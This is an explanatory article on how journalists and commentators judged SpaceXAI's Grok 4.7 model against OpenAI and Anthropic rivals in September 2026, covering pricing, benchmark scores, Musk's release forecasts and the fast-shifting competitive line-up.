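# How the press judged Grok 4.7 against OpenAI and Anthropic

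## Grok 4.7 and the market it entered

Grok 4.7 is a large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text and computer code. SpaceXAI released it on 21 September 2026, and journalists and commentators disagreed about its merits. Some wrote that it had come late to the frontier, meaning the level of the most capable models available at the time, and that it still trailed the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Others focused on cost. *SpaceXAI Grok 4.7 targets coding at reduced token cost* (Daws, 2026) described a model for coding and professional work at half the operating cost of rival systems. Both judgements could be right, since a less capable model can still be the sensible purchase if it costs less.

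### From xAI to SpaceXAI

Elon Musk started the company in 2023 under the name xAI. *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’* (Condon and O'Brien, 2026) attributes this partly to his dislike of OpenAI, which he had helped to found years earlier. The Grok chatbot was his alternative to OpenAI's ChatGPT, and the name Grok now also covers the models behind the chatbot. In 2025 xAI bought X, Musk's social network. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, announced that it had bought xAI. Musk justified the merger by pointing to AI's demand for electricity, which he expected would be cheaper to meet with data centres in orbit than on Earth.

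SpaceX listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 12 June. According to Mealha (2026), in *SpaceX makes its Nasdaq debut after the largest public offering in history*, it sold them at $135 each to raise $75 billion, at a valuation of about $1.78 trillion, in the largest public offering up to then. Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) reported that the AI business announced its new name, SpaceXAI, on X on 6 July. Musk had explained in May that xAI would stop being a separate company under SpaceX. The names xAI, SpaceXAI and SpaceX all refer to the maker of Grok 4.7. The code-hosting service GitHub (2026) still wrote of "xAI" when it announced the model to its customers, while Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, credited it to SpaceX.

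SpaceX also bought Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant that helps programmers write and debug software. News reports date the purchase differently because the deal took four months. In April, Cursor gave SpaceX an option to buy it, and the two agreed to train models together. SpaceX exercised the option on 16 June, at a price of $60 billion in shares, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), a notice from Cursor's lawyers. Articles that say SpaceX bought Cursor "in June" are referring to this step. The purchase took effect on 14 August.

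Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026) reports that businesses had made little use of xAI's products and that the company had been through job cuts and restructurings. Cursor had programmers as customers, in a part of the AI market where customers spend heavily, but it wanted computing power. In its announcement, quoted in The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*, Cursor looked forward to using "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world". GPUs are the chips used to train and run AI models.

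SpaceXAI and Cursor released their first joint product, Grok 4.5, in July, before the deal had closed. SpaceXAI promoted it more as a tool for coding and other long jobs than as a consumer chatbot. According to Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5*, the company claimed to beat some OpenAI and Anthropic models on speed, price and performance, though not their largest and latest ones. The article also notes that SpaceXAI was leasing computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, two of the companies it was trying to catch. Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, and Grok 4.7 less than six weeks after that.

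### What SpaceXAI released

Despite the small change in version number, Grok 4.7 has a new base model that is larger than Grok 4.6's, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026). A base model is the result of the first phase of training, before the developer refines it for particular kinds of work. Developers often keep one base model through several releases, as Deutscher points out, so replacing it is a bigger change than refining it again. Grok 4.6 had been more of a refinement. Its engineers had trained it for longer and added AI-generated data to improve its reasoning, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

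SpaceXAI also lengthened reinforcement learning, a later phase of training in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. For Grok 4.7, the company chose a harder mix of tasks, weighted toward problems that take many hours to complete. It reported that the resulting model was better at checking its own work and keeping track of long material. SpaceXAI also replaced the model's safeguards against dangerous requests. The company did not disclose the size of the new base model or the length of the training run in its announcement, so outsiders can judge the changes only by how the model performs.

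Grok 4.7 has the same price as Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, starting at $2 per million tokens of input (what the model reads) and $6 per million tokens of output (what it writes). Developers charge for their models by the token, a small unit of text that is often a word or part of one, and they charge more for output than for input. A fast variant of Grok 4.7 produces output at twice the speed for twice the price.

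Suppose Grok 4.7 reads 500,000 tokens of code and writes 50,000. At the standard rates, the input costs $1.00 and the output $0.30, for a total of $1.30. The same job would cost $7.50 at $10 and $50 per million tokens, the rates of Anthropic's most expensive model in the comparison. But models differ in how many tokens they need, and if Grok 4.7 needed six times as many as the Anthropic model, it would cost $7.80 and save nothing. The cost per task, meaning the total cost of finishing one job, is therefore the useful figure.

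Discounts further complicate the cost calculation. Software working through a long job resends much of the same text to the model at every step, and AI developers charge less for this repeated input. SpaceXAI did not change its headline rates between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 but raised the discounted rate from $0.30 to $0.50 per million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026).

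Customers could use Grok 4.7 from the first day in Cursor and in Grok Build, SpaceXAI's own programming tool. Other companies could connect their software to it directly or through cloud platforms. That same day, GitHub began gradually adding it to Copilot, its coding assistant, for subscribers on plans from Pro to Enterprise. Subscribers pick the model from a menu in their usual editor, and GitHub bills them at SpaceXAI's list price. This suits a cheap challenger because programmers can try the model without changing tools.

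GitHub described the new model as designed for agentic coding, in which a model plans, edits files, runs programs and corrects itself over many steps. Earlier assistants mostly suggested the next few lines of code. A language model produces only text, so agentic coding also requires a harness, the software that gives the model tools and runs it through a long task.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, describes one such harness, called Stirrup, in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Stirrup gives the model an isolated computer without internet access. On the company's test of long office projects, the model can run commands and write files there for up to 500 turns. It then either submits its finished files or declares the task impossible.

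The choice of harness can affect the result, because a model may well do better in a harness it was trained to use than in another company's. SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.7 to work with its own Grok Bot harness. Deutscher explains that this harness lets the model divide a job among several agents that work in parallel and check one another's output.

### The rival models

Four models from two companies recur in the comparisons:

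- Claude Opus 5 is Anthropic's less expensive model of the two here, with August list prices of $5 for input and $25 for output.
- Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic brought out at the start of September, was its most capable generally available model, at $10 and $50.
- GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's flagship over the summer, at $5 and $30 in August and, by SpaceXAI's listing, $4 and $20 in September.
- GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, took over as OpenAI's most capable model.

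The two September models were aimed at much the same customers as Grok 4.7. The cloud provider AWS (2026) advertised Fable 5.1 for demanding work that runs for hours. Anthropic also offers limited access to Claude Mythos 5.1, a version with fuller abilities in cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* presents the model as suited to all kinds of business work, from software engineering to science.

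Both companies had released better models in the three weeks before Grok 4.7 came out, so it matters a good deal which model Grok 4.7 is compared with. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's best model in August, but Astra was the best one that customers could buy on the day Grok 4.7 came out.

Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with a cheaper successor, priced at $8 and $40, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2*. By late October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were also on the market. September verdicts on Grok 4.7 therefore compare it with a line-up that lasted only weeks.

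### How testers compare models

Most claims that one model is ahead of another rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The rule can matter as much as the tasks. For example, Surge AI's GDP.pdf has 100 tasks on long professional documents, which total 4,592 pages, and experts wrote 1,275 criteria for the answers. The headline score credits a task only if the answer meets every criterion that applies to it. An answer that meets nine of ten criteria gets no credit, although a customer might have found it quite useful.

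Scores also depend on reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers. When GitHub (2026) added Grok 4.5 to Copilot in July, users could choose low, medium or high. SpaceXAI added a further level, "xhigh", to its documentation on 4 September, according to the change log in Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs*. The available levels vary by model, and some rivals have a top setting called "max". The labels have no common scale, so "high" may mean different amounts of work on different models.

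Higher effort settings generally produce better answers but cost more. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Claude Opus 5.5 at $0.98 per task on low effort and $10.04 on max, where it scored far better. When a model's best score is listed beside its lowest price, the two may come from different settings, so a buyer may not be able to get both at once.

The most widely quoted number in this debate is the Intelligence Index, published by Artificial Analysis. The current version, 5.0.1, is a weighted average of nine tests in four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis runs every model under the same conditions, which makes the Index a better basis for comparison than developers' own figures. But the score depends on the choice of weights. Coding counts for a quarter of the total, so a customer who wants a model only for programming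 may care little about the rest.

The contents of the Index changed both before and after Grok 4.7's release. On 4 September, seventeen days before the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.2. It added GDP.pdf and AA-Briefcase, a test of simulated office projects lasting several weeks. It dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test on which the leading models had come to score too well to be told apart. It also doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40%, because developers can tune a model to material they have seen. Version 4.3 followed, then version 5 on 27 October. Version 5 added new coding and science tests, removed three others and raised the private share to 60%.

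Each revision makes the Index harder to game, but scores are comparable only within the same version. The leading model on version 5 scores lower than several older models did in August because the tests are harder. Interpreting a gap of a few points between Grok 4.7 and another model therefore requires checking the date of the ranking.

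## What news reports and commentators said

News coverage of Grok 4.7 began on the day of its release, and much of it relied on SpaceXAI's announcement. Writers who also used independent test results were more sceptical about the cost. The reports below are examples, not a systematic sample, so they show which arguments journalists made but not how common each was.

### A model behind the leaders

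Jose Antonio Lanz's report of 21 September for the technology news site Decrypt was one of the less flattering, with the word "late" in its headline and "still in second place" in its summary. Musk had been teasing the model since late July, according to *Grok 4.7 lands after two months of Musk teasing* (2026), BriefTea's short digest of a report by the trade publication IT Brief UK.

In *Cheap Intelligence*, a column in the Indian magazine Open, Pillai placed Grok 4.7 close to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but clearly below Fable and Astra. Pillai attributed this ranking to "benchmark reports" without naming them, so readers cannot check which tests or reasoning settings it is based on. The ranking also resembles Musk's own forecast, quoted in the column's next paragraph, that Grok 4.7 would roughly match Opus 5.

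Pillai still thought the model could compete, because it was cheaper and most users do not need the best technology. That argument is reasonable for routine work, such as summarising a document or fixing a small bug, where several models would succeed. It is weaker for the long, difficult jobs SpaceXAI had in mind, where a failed attempt can waste hours and a better model may be worth the extra money.

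Grok 4.5, two versions earlier, had received much the same verdict. In July, Techzine's *Grok 4.5 challenges the coding frontier* summed it up as "Not quite Fable, much cheaper". The article rated Grok 4.5 about level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overall, but unable to match Claude Fable 5. If both verdicts are right, SpaceXAI kept pace with its rivals over the summer without catching up.

### "Twice as fast, at half the price"

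SpaceXAI advertised Grok 4.7 as "Twice as fast, at half the price of comparable models". 财经网's *Grok4.7模型正式发布* (2026), a two-sentence item on the website of the Chinese business magazine Caijing, repeated both claims and attributed them to the company. In the summary quoted earlier, Daws promised half the operating cost of rival systems, which is a stronger claim than half the price because operating cost also depends on token use.

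The price claim is easy to check. Grok 4.7's basic input rate is half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the cheaper of the two rivals in SpaceXAI's launch table, and its output rate is less than a third. The speed claim is harder to check because SpaceXAI did not say which models it was comparing or how fast any of them ran. Franzen (2026), in *Grok 4.7 pairs coding gains with the same affordable pricing*, pointed out that the company had published no tokens-per-second figure for its fast variant of Grok 4.7 either. No independent speed measurements were available when the article appeared on VentureBeat on launch day.

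Franzen's price table also shows that Grok 4.7's headline rates of $2 and $6 per million tokens apply only to prompts of up to 200,000 tokens. Above that, the rates double to $4 and $12. The model accepts up to 500,000 tokens at once, according to Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026), so programmers who give it a large body of code could well cross the threshold. At the higher rate, its input price matches the $4 that SpaceXAI listed for GPT-5.6 Sol.

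Franzen's main concern, however, was the cost of a successfully finished task, including tokens for reasoning, tool use and repeated steps. Digital Matters raised the same issue on 30 September, reporting that Grok 4.7 produced far more output per task than Grok 4.6 in independent tests, which roughly doubled the cost per task at the highest effort setting. This comparison with Grok 4.6 does not show whether Grok 4.7 was cheaper than its rivals.

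Those rivals were changing their prices as well. On launch day, Levytam (2026) reported Grok's $2 and $6 rates in *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.7 for Coding and Knowledge Work* on iClarified, an Apple news site. By 24 September the site carried headlines about Claude Opus 5.5, with lower prices, and a 50% price cut from OpenAI with GPT-6 Sol and Luna. When Pillai's column came out three days later, both models it described as close to Grok 4.7 had newer versions.

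Pillai also said that Chinese models were cheaper still but distrusted in many markets over privacy and security. Another item in the same column gives a reason for such distrust, reporting that the Chinese developer Z.ai had admitted that its coding tool, ZCode, uploaded users' code to overseas servers without their consent.

Distrust of Chinese models could help SpaceXAI, but customers who avoid them have other cheap options. In Franzen's table, two American models cost less than Grok 4.7. Meta's Muse Spark costs $1.25 and $4.25 per million tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna costs $0.20 and $1.20. Qwen3.8-Max, a Chinese model, has the same basic rates as Grok. Pillai's argument therefore depends on Grok being better than the other cheap models, and token prices alone can't show that.

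### Features and test scores

Some reports focused on what the model was designed to do. *SpaceXAI, kodlama ve uzun süreli görevler için geliştirdiği Grok 4.7'yi tanıttı* (2026), from the Turkish technology site Webrazzi, highlighted complex tasks, self-checking and new safeguards. *سبيس إكس إيه آي تطلق نموذجها الجديد جروك 4.7* (2026), an agency report in the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm, emphasised longer independent work and the use of tools. It presented the launch as strengthening the company's position in models for programming and complex professional tasks. SpaceXAI had promoted the same features, so these reports are better evidence of the company's message than of the model's quality.

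Deutscher also reported the company's results on CursorBench 4.0, a coding test. Grok 4.7 cost an average of $4.69 per task, less than GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5.1. Deutscher mentioned that the test came from Cursor, which SpaceX owns, and that SpaceX had run the two rivals in versions that favour quality over low cost. Cheaper settings might have narrowed the cost gap. Fable 5.1 also scored higher than Grok on this test.

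Deutscher also included GPT-6 Astra, which SpaceXAI had left out of its main table. On EEBench, an electrical engineering test, Grok 4.7 easily beat Fable 5.1 but scored below Astra. SpaceXAI's announcement had included Astra in a separate chart of EEBench results, so Deutscher's comparison was more complete than the main table but probably not an independent check.

BriefTea reported that Grok 4.7 scored 64% on the same test, up from 53% for Grok 4.6, and noted that the figure came from the company's own testing. That caveat matters, although a company's tests can still be accurate. The larger limitation is that improvement over an older Grok model doesn't show how Grok compares with its competitors.

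The harshest reading of the scores came from Cross (2026), in *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success*, on the small site Auton AI News. Cross argued that a model built to run for hours "fails more often than it succeeds" on tests of such work, citing its scores of 46.3% on CursorBench and 19.6% on the Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark. Cross also cited a 29% rate of hallucination, or presenting something false as fact, on a knowledge test by Artificial Analysis.

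Based on the legal score, Cross advised customers to plan for about five runs per success. That figure is one divided by 0.196, and it assumes that every run has the same chance of succeeding. The model may instead complete some legal tasks almost every time and others never, in which case repeated runs would add little. Someone would also have to check each result to know which run had succeeded.

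Cross's criticism would apply even more strongly to Grok 4.7's rivals. On the same legal test, SpaceXAI reported 6.7% for Fable 5.1 and 2.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which by Cross's method would mean about 15 and 40 runs per success. The test is evidently very hard for all three models. The low score is a good reason to supervise Grok 4.7's legal work, but not a reason to prefer either rival.

Cross also warned that costs "add up fast" at 81,000 output tokens per run. At Grok's basic rate, the output of five such runs would cost about $2.43. Input would add to that, but a lawyer's time checking the five drafts would probably cost far more.

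The table lists the reports whose evidence is clearest, in order of publication.

| Report | Outlet and date | Main point | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levytam | iClarified, 21 September | A model for coding and office work | CursorBench score and list prices |
| Franzen | VentureBeat, 21 September | Low token prices, but possibly high cost per task | Developers' price lists and independent tests |
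| Deutscher | SiliconANGLE, 21 September | SpaceX's most capable model, with mixed results against rivals | SpaceXAI's test results |
| 财经网 | Caijing's website, 22 September | Double speed at half the price | SpaceXAI's claim |
| Cross | Auton AI News, 22 September | Unreliable on long tasks | Benchmark scores, some from Artificial Analysis |
| BriefTea | BriefTea, 22 September | A larger model at an unchanged price | IT Brief UK's report of SpaceXAI's tests |
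| Pillai | Open, 27 September | Behind the best models, but cheaper | Unnamed "benchmark reports" |
| Digital Matters | Digital Matters, 30 September | Same token price, higher cost per task | Independent tests |

### Second place or third

After the launch, Musk said that Grok ranked third in agentic coding. Decrypt wrote "second place", but Musk may have been counting models and Decrypt companies. If two Anthropic models led a ranking and Grok came next, Grok would be third among models and SpaceXAI would be second among companies.

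Decrypt's phrase could also refer to SpaceXAI's launch table, in which Grok 4.7 came second on four of the seven tests. The table includes only two rival models, neither of them Astra, so a ranking with more models could easily put Grok lower. Musk's remark was only about agentic coding, while the table also covers legal, medical and office work.

Grok 4.6's position had already depended on which ranking was used. On 20 August, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026) featured a post by Musk about the Agentic Index, which is Artificial Analysis's ranking of models on tool use and multi-step tasks. Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 tied for first with 59 points each, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An earlier VentureBeat article, which Franzen links to, had described Grok 4.6 as third best on Artificial Analysis, tied with GPT-5.6 Sol.

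The programme MTS made the bolder claim that Grok had beaten GPT-6 Astra on real-world tasks. One of SpaceXAI's own results supports this. On GDPval, which consists of tasks done by professionals such as nurses and financial analysts, the company reported an Elo score of 1,695 for Grok 4.7 and 1,542 for Astra. Elo scores are based on head-to-head comparisons, and on the usual scale a 153-point lead means an expected win rate of about 71%. But Astra came out ahead in electrical engineering, which is also real-world work.

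## Whether the model was late: forecasts and release dates

Decrypt's headline called Grok 4.7 late, which was true in two senses. The model came out days after the dates Musk had promised, and weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic had models just as good.

### What Musk promised

Musk was already talking about Grok 4.7 in mid-August, when SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6. According to a headline from the financial news service Newsquawk, he called it significantly better than Grok 4.6 and expected it in three to four weeks. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* gave the same window and quoted his prediction that the model would "exceed all current models" after more training on a large store of SpaceX data. Counting from Grok 4.6's release on 12 August, that window ran from 2 to 9 September.

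The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that Musk had promised the model in ten days, which it took to mean about 12 September. He must therefore have posted this around 2 September, just as his original window opened, and the new date was three days after that window closed. SpaceXAI released the model on 21 September, nine days after the new date. The company didn't mention the earlier dates or explain the delay in its announcement.

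The delay was small. Grok 4.7 came 40 days after Grok 4.6, which had come 35 days after Grok 4.5, so a customer who didn't follow Musk on X would hardly have noticed it.

Musk's forecasts of the model's strength changed more than the dates did. Basenor's *Grok 4.6 vs 4.7* (2026), a retailer's blog post, quotes him as writing on 15 August that Grok 4.7 "has a good chance of exceeding all current models in intelligence". This was more cautious than the version Axios had quoted. Both versions referred to "current" models, so it is fairer to Musk to judge them against the models available in August.

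But Musk also made a forecast that covered future models. The AI startup Cognition had written in August that Grok 4.6 was ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and slightly behind Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Musk replied that Anthropic might soon release something better, but that he would be surprised if any model beat Grok 4.7 in real-world engineering, The Standard reported. New releases from rivals therefore don't excuse a wrong forecast, and SpaceXAI's own launch results suggest it was wrong. On the coding test CursorBench, Fable 5.1 scored 51.8% and Grok 4.7 scored 46.3%.

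Musk's technical forecasts had mixed results. He had said that Grok 4.7 would have 2.1 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and that it would run slightly slower than Grok 4.6 but use tokens more efficiently. SpaceXAI says it runs Grok 4.7 at the same speed as Grok 4.6, which is better than Musk predicted. The token forecast looks wrong, since the new model produced far more output per task in independent tests.

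The lower forecast, which Pillai quoted without a date, dates from mid-September. 凤凰网's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026), a Chinese report of 15 September, says that Musk posted it the day before, which was 14 September in China and possibly still the 13th in the United States. His ten days had just run out, and the launch was a week away.

Musk now expected Grok 4.7 to be about level with Opus 5.0, "not 5.1", stronger at some things and weaker at others. (By "5.1" he may have meant Fable 5.1, Anthropic's newest model.) He also said that the model's multimodal performance, such as its handling of images alongside text, still needed fixing. He predicted that Grok 4.8 would be a noticeable improvement, that Grok 4.9 was "probably Astra/Fable class", and that Grok 5 might be better than anything, which was much the same as what he had said about Grok 4.7 a month earlier.

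Musk's new forecast lowered his target by less than it sounds. Opus 5 had been the top model on the Intelligence Index in August, so he had gone from promising to beat that month's best model to promising to match it. By mid-September, though, a model that matched Opus 5 would have trailed the leaders.

### The reception of Grok 4.6

Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Grok 4.6 at 61 on the Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Fable 5 (62) and Opus 5 (63). It wrote that the result brought SpaceXAI "back to the intelligence frontier alongside OpenAI, behind only Anthropic".

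Grok had quickly narrowed the gap to the top model. In mid-July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) had put Grok 4.5 at 54, six points behind Fable 5 in first place. By August, Grok 4.6 was two points behind the leader. The July and August scores aren't strictly comparable, because Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 all scored two points higher in August, which suggests that the scale had moved. But a uniform shift wouldn't affect the gaps.

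Grok 4.6's best results were on agentic work. On GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, only Opus 5 scored higher. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, Grok 4.6 ranked about level with Fable 5 and behind Opus 5. It took about 53 turns per task, compared with about 103 for Opus 5, which lowers the cost because there is less text to process again.

Some of the press coverage was warm too. 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* said the company seemed to be repairing Grok's reputation. Axios wrote that Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had "muscled their way back into AI's elite ranks", but it also quoted John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, who did not think they had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic. Axios warned that OpenAI and Anthropic both had more capable models waiting.

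Musk conceded part of this in a post on 15 August, calling Fable 5 "smarter overall" and recommending Grok 4.6 as much faster and cheaper. Pillai gave a similar assessment of Grok 4.7 six weeks later.

### What rivals released before Grok 4.7

Axios's warning came true within three weeks. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, as Boero (2026) reported in *Anthropic dévoile Claude Fable 5.1 et Claude Mythos 5.1*. OpenAI followed with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, although only businesses could use it at first, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Meta also had a new model that week, Muse Spark 1.3, and Artificial Analysis announced that Meta, too, had reached the frontier.

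Fable 5.1 clearly improved on Fable 5, at least by Anthropic's figures. *Claude Fable 5.1 geldi, test sonuçları Fable 5’i geride bıraktı* (Küstür, 2026) lists scores of 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 42.0% for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests long command-line tasks. The gain was only about three points on an older version of CursorBench.

On 9 September, the last day of Musk's original window, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gave both new models 53 points on the revised Index, six more than GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 had been tied, only two points behind the best model. The revised Index contained harder tests, which may explain some of the wider gap, but a model that matched GPT-5.6 Sol was still clearly further from the top than it would have been a month before.

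The table sets Musk's forecasts beside the releases.

| Date in 2026 | Release | Musk's forecast for Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | |
| 8 July | Grok 4.5 | |
| By 10 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | |
| Between mid-July and 12 August | Claude Opus 5 | |
| 12 August | Grok 4.6 | Around this date: three to four weeks away, and will "exceed all current models" |
| 15 August | | A "good chance" of exceeding them |
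| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | |
| About 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Ten days away |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | |
| 14 September | | Roughly level with Claude Opus 5 |
| 21 September | Grok 4.7 | |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | |
| By 24 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | |
| About 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | |

The date for Opus 5 is inferred from Artificial Analysis's rankings, which still had Fable 5 in first place on 17 July and had Opus 5 ahead of it by 12 August.

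Releasing Grok 4.7 on time would not have helped SpaceXAI much. The earliest date Musk's first promise allowed was 2 September, a day after Fable 5.1 came out and a day before Astra. Any later date in the window would have put Grok 4.7 behind both. It would have been compared with August's models only if it had come out in August, which Musk never promised.

If Grok 4.7 was about as strong as Opus 5, as Musk forecast, Anthropic had reached that level roughly six to nine weeks earlier. The lag was arguably longer, because Fable 5 was only a point below Opus 5 in August and had first appeared on 9 June, fifteen weeks before Grok 4.7. However, Vonk (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.1 is out, and the saving lives in the cache* that Fable 5 went offline after three days under a US government directive. Grok 4.6 had drawn level with GPT-5.6 Sol about five weeks after that model's release. On these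 figures, SpaceXAI was a month or two behind the leaders, and Grok 4.7 did not narrow the gap.

Even Musk's lower forecast may have been too optimistic for some kinds of work. Anthropic reported 52.3% for Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and SpaceXAI reported 38.0% for Grok 4.7. Each company tested its own model, so the comparison is rough, but both reported 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 14-point gap is probably too large to come from differences in testing alone.

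### GPT-6 Sol, a day later

OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol one day after the Grok launch. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026) dates the new models, GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna, to 22 September. The website of 财经网 reported the news on 23 September, Chinese time, which is consistent with that date. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only OpenAI model in SpaceXAI's main table, so one of the table's two outside competitors was already out of date.

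The release undermined the price comparison more than the test scores. Digital Matters describes the release as essentially a price cut, because the only independent measurement published on launch day found no gain in capability. If that is right, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in the table were still a fair guide to OpenAI's mid-priced model.

OpenAI's model had been listed at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, but GPT-6 Sol cost $2 and $10. Grok 4.7's input price of $2 had been half that of OpenAI's model and now matched it. Its output price of $6 was still lower, but the discount had shrunk from 70% to 40%.

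OpenAI improved the model itself about a week later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* advertises what the company calls "near-Astra intelligence" at the same $2 and $10. Musk had tentatively planned for Grok 4.9 to reach Astra's level, and OpenAI was now claiming to offer nearly that level at Grok's input price.

### A better model, a cooler reception

SpaceXAI reported higher scores for Grok 4.7 than for Grok 4.6 on all seven tests in its launch table. Yet one writer described Grok 4.6 as "back to the intelligence frontier", while another described Grok 4.7 as "still in second place". Nobody has measured the tone of the coverage as a whole, so the contrast may be partly chance. Still, the dates suggest why opinion could cool while the model improved.

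The main explanation is that "frontier" describes a model's position relative to other models. Grok 4.6 came out when the leading models were within two points of one another. Anthropic and OpenAI then pulled ahead in the first three days of September. Grok 4.7 would have had to improve as much as their models did just to keep Grok 4.6's place.

The tests also now separated models more clearly. In August, Grok 4.6 scored 88.4% on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, in line with the leaders. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* lists a switch to version 4.0 among its September changes. On that version, SpaceXAI reported 20.3% for Grok 4.6 and 57.9% for Fable 5.1. Grok 4.7 nearly doubled Grok 4.6's score but was still about 20 points behind Fable 5.1. Grok 4.6 may therefore have kept up with the leaders in August partly because the older test was too easy to show the difference.

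Not every change to the Index hurt Grok. Artificial Analysis also replaced a customer-service test, on which Grok 4.6 had been among the top two, with AutomationBench-AA, a test of business workflows. Grok 4.6 came second on the new test, scoring 67% to Astra's 69%.

SpaceXAI had claimed less for Grok 4.6 than for Grok 4.7. It said Grok 4.6 was comparable to GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, and the Index scored it within a point of both. In August, Musk promised that Grok 4.7 would beat every current model, and he lowered that forecast only a week before the launch. Readers who remembered the promise had reason to be disappointed when Grok 4.7 only matched Opus 5, even though that result would have put SpaceXAI level with the leader in August.

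## What the company's own figures show

The launch table from SpaceXAI compares Grok 4.7 with its predecessor and two outside models on seven benchmarks. Each model's reasoning effort is in brackets, and the best score in each row is in bold:

| Test | Grok 4.7 (xhigh) | Fable 5.1 (max) | GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | Grok 4.6 (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 | 46.3% | **51.8%** | 41.7% | 40.4% |
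| DeepSWE v1.1 | 71.0% (high) | 70.0% | **72.7%** | 65.2% |
| EEBench | **64.0%** | 56.4% | 39.4% | 53.0% |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 (Elo) | 1,657 | **1,678** | 1,487 | 1,546 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 38.0% | **57.9%** | 37.3% | 20.3% |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | **19.6%** | 6.7% | 2.5% | 15.8% |
| HealthBench Professional | 56.7% | **62.1%** | 60.5% | 48.5% |

The tests ask for very different things:

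- CursorBench, from Cursor, asks a model to carry out vague requests from real programming sessions, usually across several files.
- DeepSWE, from the data company Datacurve, asks for substantial changes to open-source software.
- EEBench, which the electronics-design company Atopile runs, asks for circuits and other hardware that would physically work.
- AA-Briefcase, from Artificial Analysis, asks for spreadsheets, presentations and memos in simulated business projects.
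- Terminal-Bench, from an open community project of the same name, asks a model to finish long jobs by typing commands.
- The Harvey benchmark, from a company that sells AI to law firms, asks for legal documents drawn from a client's files.
- HealthBench Professional, from OpenAI, asks for replies to conversations about clinical care.

Averaging the columns would make little sense, because even the percentages measure different things. On the Harvey test, work that misses one criterion scores zero, while on HealthBench a partly good reply gets partial credit. So Grok 4.7's scores of 19.6% in law and 56.7% in medicine don't mean it is three times as good at medicine.

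### Counting the results

Grok 4.7 comes first on two of the seven tests, electrical engineering and legal work. It beats GPT-5.6 Sol on five and Fable 5.1 on three. Fable 5.1 comes first on four tests, the most of any model.

Some of these results are too close to mean much. Grok 4.7 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.7 points on Terminal-Bench, which has 66 tasks, so the lead is less than half a task. SpaceXAI's sister company Cursor reprinted the table on its website with 37.6% for Grok 4.7 instead of 38.0%, which cuts the lead to 0.3 points. Neither company explained the difference.

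The three newest models are also nearly tied on DeepSWE. The test has 113 tasks, according to Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, so the 2.7 points between first and third place amount to about three tasks. Reported scores can also vary slightly for the same model, version and setting. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), a technical description published in August, put Grok 4.6 at 65.9% on high effort, while the September table has 65.2%.

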